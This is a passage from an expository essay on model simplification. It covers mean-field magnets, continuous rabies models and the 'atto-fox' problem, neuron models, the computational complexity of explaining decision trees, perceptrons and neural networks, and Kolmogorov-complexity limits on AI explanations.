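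Mean-field theory also gets the shape of the transition wrong. Just below the transition, magnetization grows as a power of how far the temperature is below it. *Computational Methods in Quantum Field Theory* (2007) compares the mean-field power, 1/2, with the exact power for the square grid, 1/8, which makes magnetism appear much more abruptly. At 1% below their respective transition temperatures, the exact magnetization is 69% of its maximum and the mean-field prediction is 17%.

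The mean-field prediction of a transition was never good evidence that one exists. *Configurational Mean-Field Reduced Transfer Matrix Method for Ising Systems* (2020) points out that any method that requires the average to reproduce itself assumes a transition. The equation m = tanh(zJm/kT) has a transition for every positive z, so it would have predicted one whether or not the magnet had it. The error came to light only because Ising could solve the chain without the approximation.

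Reducing a solid magnet to a chain makes the model exactly solvable but loses the phenomenon that Lenz wanted to model. Allowing spins to point only up or down can have the opposite effect and create a transition. According to *Data Field Theory* (2026), the Ising model has a transition in two dimensions, whereas the more physical Heisenberg model, in which spins can point in any direction, does not. In three dimensions, according to the same source, the Ising model is at least qualitatively right about ferromagnets. So restricting spins to two directions may be harmless for a block of iron but not for a very thin film.

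### A billionth of a fox

In 1986 James Murray and two colleagues published a model of rabies spreading among European foxes. It describes the foxes by their density, the number per square kilometre, which can take any positive value. This allows a few differential equations to describe the epidemic and give the speed at which it advances. The equations produce a wave of infection, followed by several smaller waves after the fox population has recovered.

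In 1991 Denis Mollison looked at how the second wave starts. Campillo and Lobry (2011), in *Effect of population size in a Prey-Predator model*, quote his finding that the density of infected foxes falls to about one "atto-fox", or 10⁻¹⁸ of a fox, per square kilometre. At that density, the surface of the Earth would hold less than a billionth of a fox, yet the model starts the second wave from this remnant.

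The model's rates, listed in *The Characteristics of Epidemics and Invasions with Thresholds* (Cruickshank, Gurney and Veitch, 1999), explain how the density gets so low. Infected foxes that are not yet infectious become rabid or die at a combined rate of 13.5 per year. Without new infections, their density after t years is e^(−13.5t) times its starting value, so one fox per square kilometre becomes about three atto-foxes after three years. In a real forest, the last infected fox would have died long before then. An exponential curve never reaches zero, and Mollison blamed the unrealistic result more on this use of continuous densities than on the absence of chance from the model.

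Cruickshank and colleagues put back a minimum density of rabid foxes, below which the disease cannot grow. To estimate it, they assumed that a rabid fox lives for at most ten days and worked out how far it could wander in that time. This gave a minimum between 0.001 and 0.0045 per square kilometre, compared with a peak of about 0.3 during the epidemic. With such a minimum, the later waves disappear and the foxes return to full numbers without rabies. Gurney and Nisbet had earlier found that even a minimum of one rabid fox per million square kilometres is enough to stop the later waves.

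Adding the minimum affects the first wave much less. On its own, it slows the wave by about 30%. But modellers infer the transmission rate, which is how easily foxes infect one another, from the lowest fox density at which rabies persists, and adding the minimum changes that estimate. After Cruickshank and colleagues refitted the rate, the wave's speed was close to the original prediction. Leaving out the minimum therefore did little harm to the explanation of how fast rabies advances, although it ruined the explanation of why the disease comes back.

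However, *Seasonal forcing drives spatio-temporal pattern formation in rabies epidemics* (Festenberg, Gross and Blasius, 2007) describes smaller waves behind the first as a regular feature of real outbreaks in Europe. The continuous model therefore produced the right pattern for a reason that could not be true of foxes. Comparing its waves with a map of real outbreaks would not have revealed the error.

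To find a better explanation, Festenberg and colleagues started from a detailed simulation by Jeltsch and others. It divides the land into cells, each of which can hold one fox family. Once a year, young foxes leave home and travel up to 60 cells, and they can carry rabies with them. Jeltsch and his colleagues thought that rare long journeys caused the later waves. Festenberg and colleagues removed parts of the simulation one at a time:

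- When migrating foxes could spread rabies only where they settled, and not along the way, the waves hardly changed.
- When no foxes migrated, only the first wave remained, because nothing refilled the empty land.
- When foxes could travel no further than two cells, the waves moved more slowly but kept their pattern.
- When a rule that refilled most of the empty cells once a season replaced migration altogether, the waves still appeared.

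They concluded that the important factor is foxes resettling empty land each year, not making long journeys. When foxes return to the land behind a rabies wave, the wave can split in two, and one half travels back the way it came. The model that shows this is about as simple as Murray's, but it represents whole fox families and includes seasons.

Modellers have proposed other repairs for the atto-fox problem. Fowler (2021), in *Atto-Foxes and Other Minutiae*, suggests adding a reservoir in which a few individuals can survive, and *Pools versus Queues* describes simulations that count whole animals and include chance. Rabies dies out in a model with a minimum density but could return in one with a reservoir, so modellers need some knowledge of foxes to choose between them.

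### How many animals are enough

Continuous equations, which allow fractions of an animal, can miss extinctions even in large populations. Campillo and Lobry report that modellers widely regard a million individuals as completely safe for such equations, and they constructed a counterexample. They took a standard predator-prey equation, which predicts endless regular cycles, and added the random variation that comes from individual births and deaths. The size of this variation depends on how many animals one unit of prey represents. With 4 million animals per unit, the predators died out in all 1,000 simulated runs. With 10 million they died out in 87% of runs, and with 20 million in none.

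The change is sharp because the cycle passes very close to an unstable balance point, where a small random push can send the populations onto a much wider loop on which the prey fall below one animal. A smaller population gets larger pushes, and a less extreme loop is enough to bring it down to its last animal.

Campillo and Lobry admit that the example is to some extent exceptional, since it needs a predator death rate within about 0.3% of a particular value. But they show that a death rate that varies with the seasons can pass through the dangerous range repeatedly, and in that case 10 million animals per unit were too few for the continuous equations to be reliable. A large population therefore doesn't guarantee that the equations will work, although the example doesn't show that they usually fail at this size.

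### When averages predict extinction

The error can also go the other way. *The importance of being discrete* (Shnerb, Louzoun and colleagues, 2000) describes two kinds of particle that wander at random over a grid. A particles never die. Each B particle dies at rate μ and divides at rate λ for every A particle on its site. In the averaged equation, B grows at rate λn − μ, where n is the average number of A particles per site. With λ = 10, μ = 2 and n = 0.1, that rate is −1, so B should quickly die out.

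When Shnerb and colleagues simulated individual particles, the B population grew. The average was misleading because no B ever meets a tenth of an A. Most sites have no A, and B particles there die. But on a site that has one, they multiply much faster than they die, and the colony follows the A as it moves. In d dimensions, the number of B particles on the site of a single A grows at approximately

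λ − μ − 2d·D_B − 2d·D_A·ln(λ/D_B)

where D_A and D_B are the rates at which the particles hop in each direction. The third term is the loss of B particles that hop away. The fourth is the setback each time the A moves to a neighbouring site, where the colony is thinner by a factor of about λ/D_B. With d = 2, D_A = 0.1 and D_B = 0.5, the total is 10 − 2 − 2 − 1.2 = 4.8. The colony therefore grows fast under conditions in which the averaged equation predicts extinction.

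Shnerb and colleagues then claimed that on a large enough surface "life always wins", although they noted that one simulated population died out when they made the system four times smaller. The mathematicians Kesten and Sidoravicius (2003) later showed in *Branching Random Walk with Catalysts* that the general claim is too strong. They proved that in one or two dimensions the expected number of B particles at a site grows without limit, whatever the rates, but that if the death rate is high enough, every site eventually becomes empty of B particles and stays empty.

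Both results can be true because an expected number is an average over all possible histories. If one history in a million ends with 10¹² particles at a site and the rest end with none, the expected number is a million, but a scientist watching a single system will almost certainly see extinction. Averaging over histories therefore hid a population's extinction, just as averaging over space had hidden that a population could survive.

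### Neurons

Neurons communicate by spikes, which are brief jumps in voltage. The standard detailed account, the Hodgkin–Huxley model, follows the flow of sodium and potassium ions through the cell's membrane with four equations and tens of parameters. The much simpler integrate-and-fire model has one variable, the voltage v:

v′ = I + a − bv

Here v′ is the rate of change of v, I is the input current, and a and b are constants. When v reaches a threshold h, the model records a spike and resets v to a lower value c. Because the equation is linear, one can solve it and get an exact formula for the time between spikes under a constant input:

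(1/b) · ln[(I + a − bc) / (I + a − bh)]

The formula does not depend on earlier spikes, since each reset erases everything that came before it. Under a constant input, all the gaps between spikes are therefore equal. This is a weakness, because many real neurons slow down after the first few spikes or fire in bursts with pauses between them.

*Which Model to Use for Cortical Spiking Neurons?* (Izhikevich, 2004) compares eleven models by how many arithmetic operations they need to simulate one millisecond and by which of 20 firing properties of real neurons they can reproduce. The integrate-and-fire model needs four operations and a comparison with the threshold. By Izhikevich's description, it has three of the 20 properties: it fires steadily, its rate rises smoothly with the input, and it adds up inputs that arrive close together. The Hodgkin–Huxley model can reproduce all 20 with suitable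 parameters but needs 1,200 operations.

His own model, from 2003, needs 13 operations and can also produce all 20 patterns. It has two variables and four new parameters, a, b, c and d:

v′ = 0.04v² + 5v + 140 − u + I

u′ = a(bv − u)

After a spike, the model resets v to c and adds d to u. Because u is not reset, it carries the effect of earlier spikes forward and can delay the next one. Izhikevich points out that both additions are necessary, because without u the model cannot produce bursts, and without v² it becomes equivalent to another linear model and produces fewer patterns.

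Izhikevich was comparing his own model with others, and the operation counts partly depend on his choices. One step of the Hodgkin–Huxley model takes 120 operations, and he reached the total of 1,200 by using ten steps per millisecond. If a user needs more precise spike times and shortens the steps of the less computationally demanding models too, the difference in operation counts shrinks. Step size doesn't affect the comparison of firing patterns, because the integrate-and-fire model can't burst at any step size.

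A simplified model can reproduce a behaviour without explaining it. Some neurons in the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, are silent at rest and fire when other cells inhibit them. Izhikevich attributes this to two ion currents: inhibition switches on the h-current and makes the calcium T-current available again. His model can reproduce the behaviour with suitable values of its four parameters, a, b, c and d, but it includes neither current, so it cannot predict the effect of a drug that blocks the T-current. A model of the Hodgkin–Huxley type can include both currents, with parameters that physiologists can measure, and Izhikevich recommends that type for studying how behaviour depends on physiology. His own model is better suited to large networks, and he used it to simulate 1,000 connected neurons in real time on an ordinary desktop computer.

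### Finding out what a simplification removed

How much a modeller removes is a poor guide to how much behaviour is lost. Izhikevich replaced tens of parameters with four and kept all 20 patterns. Festenberg and colleagues discarded nearly everything the simulation contained about how foxes travel, and their model still produced the waves. Murray's model left out many things, but omitting just one of them, the fact that foxes come in whole numbers, was enough to make its account of the second wave false. A simplified model loses a behaviour when that behaviour depends on a removed feature, so modellers need ways to find out whether it does.

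One way to check a simplified model is to put back part of what was left out and see how much the answer changes. For the pendulum, replacing sin θ with θ − θ³/6 instead of θ multiplies the period by approximately 1 + θ₀²/16, where θ₀ is the largest angle of the swing. At 5 degrees this adds 0.05%. At 90 degrees it adds 15%, which is most of the true 18% and clearly shows that the small-angle formula is out of its range. *Systematic approximations* provides a stronger check, with formulas for a lower and an upper limit on the period. At 90 degrees the limits are 1.172 and 1.185 times the small-angle period, so a user can tell how large the error might be without knowing the exact value. Neither check would reveal the missing rotation, because both cover only the period of a swing.

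Extreme cases are better at revealing missing types of behaviour. The right answer is known or easy to work out for a pendulum standing upright, a magnet with only two neighbours per spin or a population of less than one animal. Modellers could find the atto-fox problem without any new theory, by looking at the smallest number in the output. Campillo and Lobry recommend a similar check for models that include random variation of unknown strength, which is to try several strengths and see whether the result changes.

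The most informative check is to compare the simple model with a fuller simulation, especially one whose parts can be removed one at a time. This can expose a shared mistake that Levins's test of agreement between models would miss. Festenberg and colleagues note that many rabies models use continuous densities, so the agreement of those models about later waves was weak evidence. But running a fuller simulation is not enough to identify the cause of the waves. Jeltsch and colleagues had the same simulation and attributed the waves to long journeys, but the waves continued when somebody removed those journeys. The simulation is also still a model of foxes, and Festenberg and colleagues say only that the waves seen in nature may come from splitting. In their model, the distance between waves is proportional to the time between successive refillings of the land, a relationship field biologists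 could look for.

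## What has been proved about simplicity and explanation

The argument for simplifying assumes that known methods give correct answers about a simple model. Computer scientists have tested this assumption by proving how fast the computation needed to answer a given type of question grows with the size of a given type of model. Other proofs set limits on how short a description can be if it stands in for a complex model and has to match every output.

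### Three questions about one decision

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares decision trees, perceptrons and neural networks in this way. All the models take yes-or-no inputs and give a yes-or-no decision. A perceptron is a linear model that adds up the weights of the "yes" inputs and decides "yes" if the total reaches a threshold.

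Suppose a bank gives loan applicants 5 points for having a job, 3 for a permanent contract, 1 for savings and 1 for being a long-standing customer, and approves anyone with at least 7 points. An applicant with all four has 10 points and gets the loan. Barceló and colleagues study three questions that someone could ask about such a decision:

- Smallest change: how few inputs have to change to reverse the decision? The answer here is one, because without the job the applicant would have only 5 points.
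- Smallest guarantee: how few inputs settle the decision, whatever values the others take? The answer is two. A job and a permanent contract already give 8 points, and no single input gives 7.
- Count: if we fix some of the inputs, how many ways of filling in the rest does the model accept? With nothing fixed, the bank approves 5 of the 16 possible cases. Four of them combine a job with a permanent contract, and the fifth has a job, savings and a long-standing account but no permanent contract. If we fix the job at "yes", the bank approves 5 of 8 cases, or 62.5%.

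For any perceptron, we can answer the first two questions by sorting the inputs by importance. In an accepted case, an input's importance is the number of points the case would lose if that input changed, so it is negative if the change would raise the score. Changing the two most important inputs lowers the score at least as much as changing any other two, so if that does not reverse the decision, no two changes will. To find the smallest guarantee, we fix inputs in order of importance, assuming the worst about the rest, until the rest cannot reverse the decision. Fixing the job secures 5 points, and adding the contract secures 8. Sorting a thousand inputs takes only about 10,000 comparisons.

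Sorting does not help count the accepted cases, because their number depends on how the weights combine. Barceló and colleagues show that counting them is as hard as counting the ways to pack a bag without exceeding a weight limit. Each extra input doubles the number of cases, so a computer that checked a billion cases a second would need 13 days for 50 inputs and about 40 trillion years for 100.

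### Easy and hard questions

A problem is in PTIME (polynomial time) if some method always solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square. Sorting is an example. An NP-complete problem has solutions that are quick to check, but nobody knows a quick way to find one in every case. A quick method for any NP-complete problem would give quick methods for all of them. A coNP-complete problem has counterexamples that are quick to check. A #P-complete problem asks how many solutions there are, which is at least as hard as asking whether there is one. A Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem is harder than an NP-complete one because even checking a proposed solution means solving a coNP-complete problem. Most computer scientists believe that none of these harder problems has a PTIME method, and the comparisons below depend on assumptions of this kind,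 such as P ≠ NP.

Barceló and colleagues proved the following results. Their decision diagrams are decision trees whose branches may rejoin, and ordinary trees are a special case.

| Question | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | PTIME | PTIME | NP-complete |
| Smallest guarantee | NP-complete | PTIME | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Checking a proposed guarantee | PTIME | PTIME | coNP-complete |
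| Count | PTIME | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Neural networks are the hardest to explain because they can imitate any logical circuit. If x and y are each 0 or 1, a unit that computes max(0, 1 − x) gives "not x", and one that computes max(0, x + y − 1) gives "x and y". A network of roughly the same size can therefore represent any logical puzzle, and a method that could always determine quickly whether the network accepts at least one input would also solve the puzzle quickly.

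The problems are already hard for networks with only a few layers, so these categories cannot separate shallow networks from deep ones. Barceló and colleagues used a finer classification to show that the smallest change is harder to find for deeper networks. For example, it is strictly harder to find for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6, if the weights do not have too many digits and a further assumption about complexity classes, of a standard kind, holds.

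Every question in the table is easier to answer about a decision diagram than about a neural network, and every question except the count is easier to answer about a perceptron than about a neural network. This is good evidence that a model's simple form makes some questions about it easier to answer.

### Trees against linear models

Neither trees nor linear models win overall. Trees are better for counting, because every case ends up in exactly one leaf. The bank could replace its points with a tree:

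1. Does the applicant have a job? If not, refuse.
2. Is the contract permanent? If so, approve.
3. Does the applicant have savings? If not, refuse.
4. Is the applicant a long-standing customer? If so, approve, and otherwise refuse.

This tree makes the same decision as the points system in all 16 cases. One approving leaf comes after two questions, which leaves two inputs free, so it covers four cases. The other comes after four questions and covers one. We can therefore count the approved cases, 4 + 1 = 5, without listing them.

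The smallest set of inputs that guarantees a decision is easier to find for a linear model than for a tree. The path a case follows through a tree always guarantees the decision, but it may include unnecessary questions. Suppose the bank's tree started by asking about savings and then continued in the same way on both branches. Savings would be on every path, even though they would never matter for an applicant with a permanent contract. An algorithm can easily drop unnecessary inputs one at a time until every remaining one is needed. But the inputs that remain can depend on the order in which others are dropped, and Barceló and colleagues proved that finding the smallest set is NP-complete even for ordinary trees.

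The disadvantage of linear models in counting is smaller than it appears in the table. If the weights are small whole numbers, a computer can go through the inputs one by one and keep a tally of how many combinations give each score. A hundred inputs with weights from 1 to 10 allow at most 1,001 different scores, so about 100,000 additions are enough. The tally becomes unmanageable only when the weights have so many digits that almost every combination has its own score. Barceló and colleagues also proved that the count for a perceptron is easy to approximate to within any chosen percentage. For neural networks, counting is #P-complete even with small whole-number weights, and under the usual assumptions no efficient algorithm can approximate the count well.

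The advantage of trees also depends on their size. PTIME means that the running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the model, and a tree can be far larger than a linear model that makes the same decisions. For example, a perceptron can represent a majority vote among 101 inputs with 101 equal weights. In a tree, every path needs at least 51 questions, because 50 answers never settle the vote, so the tree has at least 2⁵¹ leaves, or about two million billion. Counting would take time proportional to the size of that tree, which makes it impractical.

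### Explanations that cover only realistic cases

In the bank example, the smallest change was to take away the applicant's job, but that would leave a permanent contract without a job, which is impossible. If we allow only realistic cases, the smallest change involves two inputs, such as losing both the job and the contract. The smallest guarantee shrinks from two inputs to one, because a permanent contract now implies a job. The bank accepts 5 of the 12 realistic cases, compared with 5 of all 16 cases.

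Amir, Bassan and Katz (2024), in *Hard to Explain*, studied how hard the three questions are to answer when a second model, a detector, determines which cases are realistic. If the detector is a neural network, every question becomes as hard for a tree or a perceptron as for a neural network, so by this measure a simple classifier is no easier to explain than a complex one. Amir and colleagues point out that recognizing realistic data is often harder than the original task. A small tree may be able to tell pictures of the digit 0 from pictures of the digit 1, but recognizing that a picture shows a digit at all, and not a cat, may take a large network.

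Even a simple detector can make it hard to find the smallest realistic change. In the bank example, the detector could be a perceptron with a weight of 1 for having a job, −1 for a permanent contract and a threshold of 0. That case is small enough to solve by hand, but in general the problem is NP-complete when both the classifier and the detector are perceptrons, because two linear conditions can together require an exact total. Suppose the detector accepts only totals of at least 1,000, and the classifier changes its decision only for totals of at most 1,000. A realistic change then requires inputs whose weights add up to exactly 1,000, and finding such inputs is a classic NP-complete problem.

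Trees avoid this difficulty if the detector is also a tree. Attaching a copy of the classifier to every "realistic" leaf of the detector gives a single, larger tree. So for someone who cares only about realistic cases, the simplicity of the classifier may matter less than whether a simple model can also describe the data.

### Simple parts that are hard to explain together

An ensemble is a group of models that vote on each decision, such as a random forest, which is made of decision trees. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) compared ensembles with the single models inside them in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*. Finding the fewest features to change to alter a decision is in PTIME for one tree but NP-complete for an ensemble of trees. Finding the smallest set of features that guarantees the decision goes from NP-complete to Σ₂ᵖ-complete. When some features are fixed, counting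 the combinations of values for the rest that keep the decision goes from PTIME to #P-complete.

Bassan and colleagues proved that tree ensembles stay hard to explain even when every tree is below a small fixed size. A tiny tree can represent one clause of a logical formula, such as "A or B or not C", and a vote among many such trees can represent the whole formula. Most of the difficulty therefore comes from combining the trees.

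Tree ensembles do become easier to explain when they have fewer trees. A few trees can be merged into one by attaching a copy of the second tree to each leaf of the first, and so on. Three trees with 100 leaves each give at most a million combinations of leaves, which a computer can check, whereas 100 trees with three leaves each give about 5 × 10⁴⁷. Bassan and colleagues therefore recommend a few deep trees over many shallow ones. Someone who judged an ensemble by the simplicity of its parts would choose the opposite. Ensembles of linear models are hard to explain even when they have only a few members. Two are enough to make finding the smallest change NP-complete, since two linear conditions can again pin down an exact total, and five are enough to make finding the smallest guarantee Σ₂ᵖ-complete.

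Lists of rules behave much like ensembles. The bank could write its policy as a rule set:

- Approve anyone with a job and a permanent contract.
- Approve anyone with a job, savings and a long-standing account.
- Refuse everyone else.

Each rule is easier to read than a tree, but the rules overlap. The first covers four cases and the second covers two, but the bank approves only five because the applicant who meets all the conditions is counted twice. Correcting for overlaps is easy with two rules, but 30 rules can overlap in about a billion combinations.

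Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Decisions in ML Models*, found that rule sets, and rule lists in which the first matching rule decides, are considerably harder to explain than trees. Finding the smallest change takes polynomial time for trees but is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as an NP-complete problem, for rules. Even finding a guarantee from which nothing can be dropped is easy for a tree but hard for rules with at most three conditions each. The difficulty already arises in deciding whether a rule set ever refuses anybody, because one has to check whether the approving rules cover every case, which is coNP-complete, whereas for a tree one only has to look for a refusing leaf.

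These results do not apply to short rule lists, such as a ten-rule list used in a clinic. Ordyniak and colleagues also give methods that work well when there are few rules, or when the rules are short and only a few inputs need to change. With three conditions per rule and two changed inputs, the work grows as about nine times the square of the list's size.

How hard a model is to explain can also depend on the kind of number or decision it gives. An additive model gives each input its own curve and adds the results, so it has no interactions between inputs. Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025) show in *Additive Models Explained* that the common view of such models as interpretable is only partly right. If each input has a few possible values, the smallest change and the smallest guarantee can be found in polynomial time for every kind of curve they studied, because a computer can list each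 curve's values. If an input can be any number, both stay easy to find when the curves are splines, smooth curves made of short polynomial pieces. They become hard to find when each curve is a neural network or an ensemble of trees, because even finding the curve's lowest point may be hard.

Bassan and colleagues also looked at Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the inputs by averaging what each one adds to different combinations of the others. In the earlier rent model, which adds 12 euros per square metre, the Shapley value of size for a flat 20 square metres larger than average is 240 euros, provided that the inputs are independent. Shapley values are much harder to calculate for the answer to "is the rent above 1,000 euros?", because the effect of size then depends on how close the other inputs have brought the rent to 1,000. A model can therefore be harder to explain when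 its output is a yes-or-no decision than when it is a number, even if the weights are the same.

Researchers have since turned to guarantees that only have to hold with high probability. In the bank example, fixing a job and savings leads to approval in three of the four remaining cases, which may be enough for some purposes. But relaxing the guarantee does not always make the problem easier. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) describes an earlier proof that, for classifiers written as logical formulas in a standard form, the relaxed problem is at least as hard as counting.

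### Hard for a computer, hard for a person

Complexity classes describe how quickly the worst cases get harder as models grow, so they are of little use for judging any one small model. With 15 inputs there are only 32,768 possible sets of inputs, and a computer can try them all to find the smallest guarantee for a tree, even though the problem is NP-complete. A model that a person can work through by hand is almost always small enough for this. The hardness results matter for larger models that people still call interpretable because of their form, such as a list of 500 rules. Even for these larger models, programs designed for logical puzzles can often solve problems that would be impractical in the worst case.

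An answer can also be easy to compute but too long for anyone to take in. For a majority vote among 10,001 inputs, a computer can immediately find the smallest set of inputs that guarantees the result, but that set contains 5,001 inputs. Barceló and colleagues present their work as a comparison between a formal idea and common beliefs about interpretability, and they acknowledge that the ranking depends on which questions one chooses. They do not claim to have measured human understanding. Finding out whether people can follow a small tree more easily than a small linear model requires experiments.

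### The complexity gap theorem

These proofs all concern how much computation it takes to answer questions about an existing model. Other proofs concern replacing that model with a simpler one, meaning one with lower Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity of a function f, written K(f), is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes f. A function of 20 yes-or-no inputs has 1,048,576 possible cases, so if its outputs follow no pattern, the shortest program has to contain roughly the whole table of outputs, about a million bits. A few hundred bits are enough if the function adds up 20 small weights and compares the total with a threshold.

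The measure depends on the programming language, but switching languages changes K(f) by at most the length of an interpreter, since adding one lets a program in the old language run in the new one. That difference is small for a function that needs a million bits but large for one that needs a hundred. A more serious drawback is that no general method can calculate K(f). A program for f shows that K(f) is at most that program's length, but we usually cannot rule out a shorter one.

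Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, treats an explanation of a model f as a simpler function g that approximates it, and proves what Rao calls the complexity gap theorem. If K(g) is less than K(f), then g(x) differs from f(x) for at least one x. The proof is short. Suppose g and f agreed on every x. They would then be the same function, so the shortest program for g would also compute f. But then K(f) could not be greater than K(g), which contradicts the assumption. (Rao's version requires g to be shorter by more than some constant, but the argument works without one.)

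The theorem is true, but it guarantees a difference on only one input, which may be very rare. Suppose a password check takes a 1,000-bit input and accepts exactly one randomly chosen string. An exact program has to contain the password, so it needs about 1,000 bits. A program that rejects every input needs only a few bits and is wrong on one input out of 2¹⁰⁰⁰. Nobody would find that input by trying random ones. Someone who wants to know what usually happens can ignore it, but it is the only input that matters to someone looking for a hidden way into the system.

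### How error falls as descriptions get longer

Rao also defines a curve that contains more information than the theorem. For each k, it gives the smallest error that any description of at most k bits can achieve. The curve never rises as k increases, because a higher limit still allows all the shorter descriptions, and it reaches zero by k = K(f).

How error changes as the description gets longer depends on the target and on how one measures error. For the password check, the average error is almost zero from the start, while the worst-case error stays at its maximum until the description is long enough to hold the password. For a patternless function of 20 inputs, the average error falls slowly. Always guessing "no" is wrong in about half of the cases. Storing half of the function's table and guessing the rest is wrong in about a quarter, and storing three quarters is wrong in about an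 eighth.

This last figure contradicts one of Rao's theorems, which says that for nearly every patternless function, any description noticeably shorter than the full table has an average error of at least a quarter. Rao's proof works only for descriptions of up to about 18% of the table's length. Rao also claims that the average error stays above zero for every description shorter than K(f), but this is false if some inputs never occur. If nobody types the password, "refuse everything" has an average error of zero. A shorter description can therefore be correct in every case that arises, even though the complexity gap theorem is true.

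Rao derives a limit on the length needed for smooth functions. Suppose each input lies between 0 and 1, and the output changes by at most L per unit of distance. One can divide the input space into small cubes and store one value for each. Keeping the error below δ with d inputs takes about L√d/(2δ) divisions per side. With L = 1 and δ = 0.1, two inputs need 8 divisions per side and 64 cubes, but ten inputs need 16 divisions per side and about a trillion cubes.

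Rao takes this as a reason why models with many inputs are hard to explain. But the calculation gives a length that is always enough, and many functions need much less. For example, a linear function of ten inputs is also smooth, and eleven numbers describe it exactly.

Local explanations can be shorter because they have to match the target in fewer places. Any description that works everywhere also works near one input, so the best local description of a given length has a worst-case error there no larger than the best global one's. In the decision tree with twenty levels and a million leaves, a single path gives the exact decision for every applicant who gives the same twenty answers. If a function changes by at most L per unit of distance, one number describes it to within δ at all points within δ/L of the input. For example, if rent changes by at most 20 euros per square metre and an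 error of 100 euros is acceptable, one rent will do for all flats whose size is within 5 square metres of a given flat's.

Rao's proof does not support the paper's claim that the length grows only very slowly as the neighbourhood gets larger. Beyond the distance δ/L, Rao's program divides the neighbourhood into regions and returns the right value for each one, but Rao does not count the bits needed to store those values. It remains true that local explanations can be shorter, which supports methods such as LIME. The size of these methods' errors in practice has to be measured.

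### Large networks with short descriptions

K(f) measures the complexity of the function, not of the device that computes it, so a large network can have a very short exact description. Suppose a network with a billion weights makes the bank's decisions by a roundabout computation, but its outputs always match those of the four-question tree. The tree is then an exact description of what the network does. The complexity gap theorem allows this because the network's function is simple. Rudin points out that a completely faithful explanation would make the original model unnecessary. Here that would benefit the bank, which could discard the network and keep the tree.

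A network's size alone therefore does not imply that every exact description of it is long. Rao nevertheless concludes that no regulation can pursue unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand and negligible error all at once. This conclusion requires the systems in question to compute functions with a large K(f), which is plausible for a general chatbot but does not follow from the number of weights. It also requires the error to become substantial as the gap in complexity grows. In the password check, however, a longer password widens the gap and makes the average error even smaller.

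In *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, Suzuki and Wang (2026) prove that an AI that performs well in a complex environment cannot have an explanation that is both short and completely faithful. By "faithful" they mean that one can calculate the AI's output probabilities from the explanation to any desired precision.

The reasoning is roughly as follows. Suppose the explanation is ℓ bits long and the AI gives the right answer a probability of p. A standard code can then pick out the right answer with about log₂(1/p) more bits. The explanation and the code together form a program that produces the answer, so their combined length cannot be much shorter than the shortest such program. If the right answers are complex, either ℓ is large or p is small, so the explanation is long or the AI performs badly.

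This avoids the problem of the large network with a simple function, because a simple function could not do well on a complex task. But a program can always produce an answer by containing it word for word, so the shortest program is never much longer than the answer. For a chatbot whose answers run to 500 words, the inequality never implies that a faithful explanation of the whole chatbot must be much longer than 500 words. The minimum length it sets can be far higher for a system that produces detailed images. Suzuki and Wang conclude that governments should plan on explanations always being incomplete. That may well be sensible for large language models, but the inequality alone only weakly supports it.

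Both limits concern only outputs. Suppose the bank decides by adding up points, and two people try to explain how it decides. One offers the four-question tree, which gives the right decision in all 16 cases but describes a procedure the bank does not follow. The other correctly says that the bank adds points and compares the total with 7, but thinks a permanent contract is worth 1 point instead of 3. That account gives the wrong decision in one case, an applicant with a job and a permanent contract but neither savings nor a long-standing account. By the measures of Rao and of Suzuki and Wang, the tree is perfect and the points account is flawed, even though someone would learn more from the points account about how the bank reaches its decisions.

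## Simple models fitted to data: what they show and what they cost in accuracy

The bank in the last examples wrote its own rules. More often, an algorithm chooses a model's weights or questions from past cases, and its users do not know in advance what the model will contain. If the fitted model is simple enough, they can read it directly and need no stand-in. But reading it may tell them little about the part of the world the data came from. A simple model may also predict less accurately than a more complex one, although Rudin thinks this happens less often than most researchers believe.

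### What a reader can see

Räz argues that people understand linear models and decision trees in quite different ways. If a linear model predicts a flat's rent from its size and its distance from the centre, each extra square metre changes the predicted rent by the same amount at any distance, so a reader can think about size and ignore distance. A decision tree divides flats into groups by size and distance and predicts one rent for each group, so its reader has to know where the boundaries between groups are. The only models that belong to both types predict the same rent for every flat. Räz therefore doubts that any shared mathematical property makes both types interpretable.

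A decision tree is not reliably easy to explain unless its size is limited, and Räz counts only small trees as interpretable. A tree that can grow freely will keep splitting until it fits any finite dataset perfectly, so it can approximate a function of any complexity. Linear models are much less prone to this, because a flat surface cannot bend to fit every data point.

Additive models relax the linear form by replacing each weight with a curve:

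f(X) = α + f₁(X₁) + … + fₙ(Xₙ)

Rents might fall steeply in the first two kilometres from the centre and then level off. A single weight for distance cannot represent this, so an additive model gives each input a curve instead. A common fitting procedure starts with rough curves and improves one at a time while holding the others fixed, cycling through the inputs until the curves stop changing. The reader can no longer infer the whole model from its slope at one point. But the inputs still don't interact, so the reader can plot and study each curve separately.

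Another type, MARS (multivariate adaptive regression splines), relaxes the linear form in a different way. It builds its predictions from lines that bend and products of those lines, which allows some interactions between inputs but keeps each piece simple. Its fitting procedure penalizes both extra inputs and extra bends, and Räz points out that no theory determines how to weigh one penalty against the other. Someone who wants a simple model therefore has to decide whether to tolerate more inputs or more bends.

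Lipton had several objections to calling linear models interpretable. With enough inputs, a reader can no longer grasp the model as a whole. Adding or dropping an input, or preparing the data differently, can change the weights a lot. To match the accuracy of complex models, linear models often need heavily engineered inputs, which may themselves be hard to interpret.

Räz replies that the first problem affects every type of model, and that sparsity reduces it. He accepts that the other two are real, but says they concern how the model relates to the world, not whether people understand it. This seems right for unstable weights, since a reader can fully understand this year's model even if next year's has different weights. It is less convincing for engineered inputs. If one input is the logarithm of distance multiplied by an index of building age, a reader who knows its weight still has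 little idea what the model does with a particular flat.

### Asthma and pneumonia

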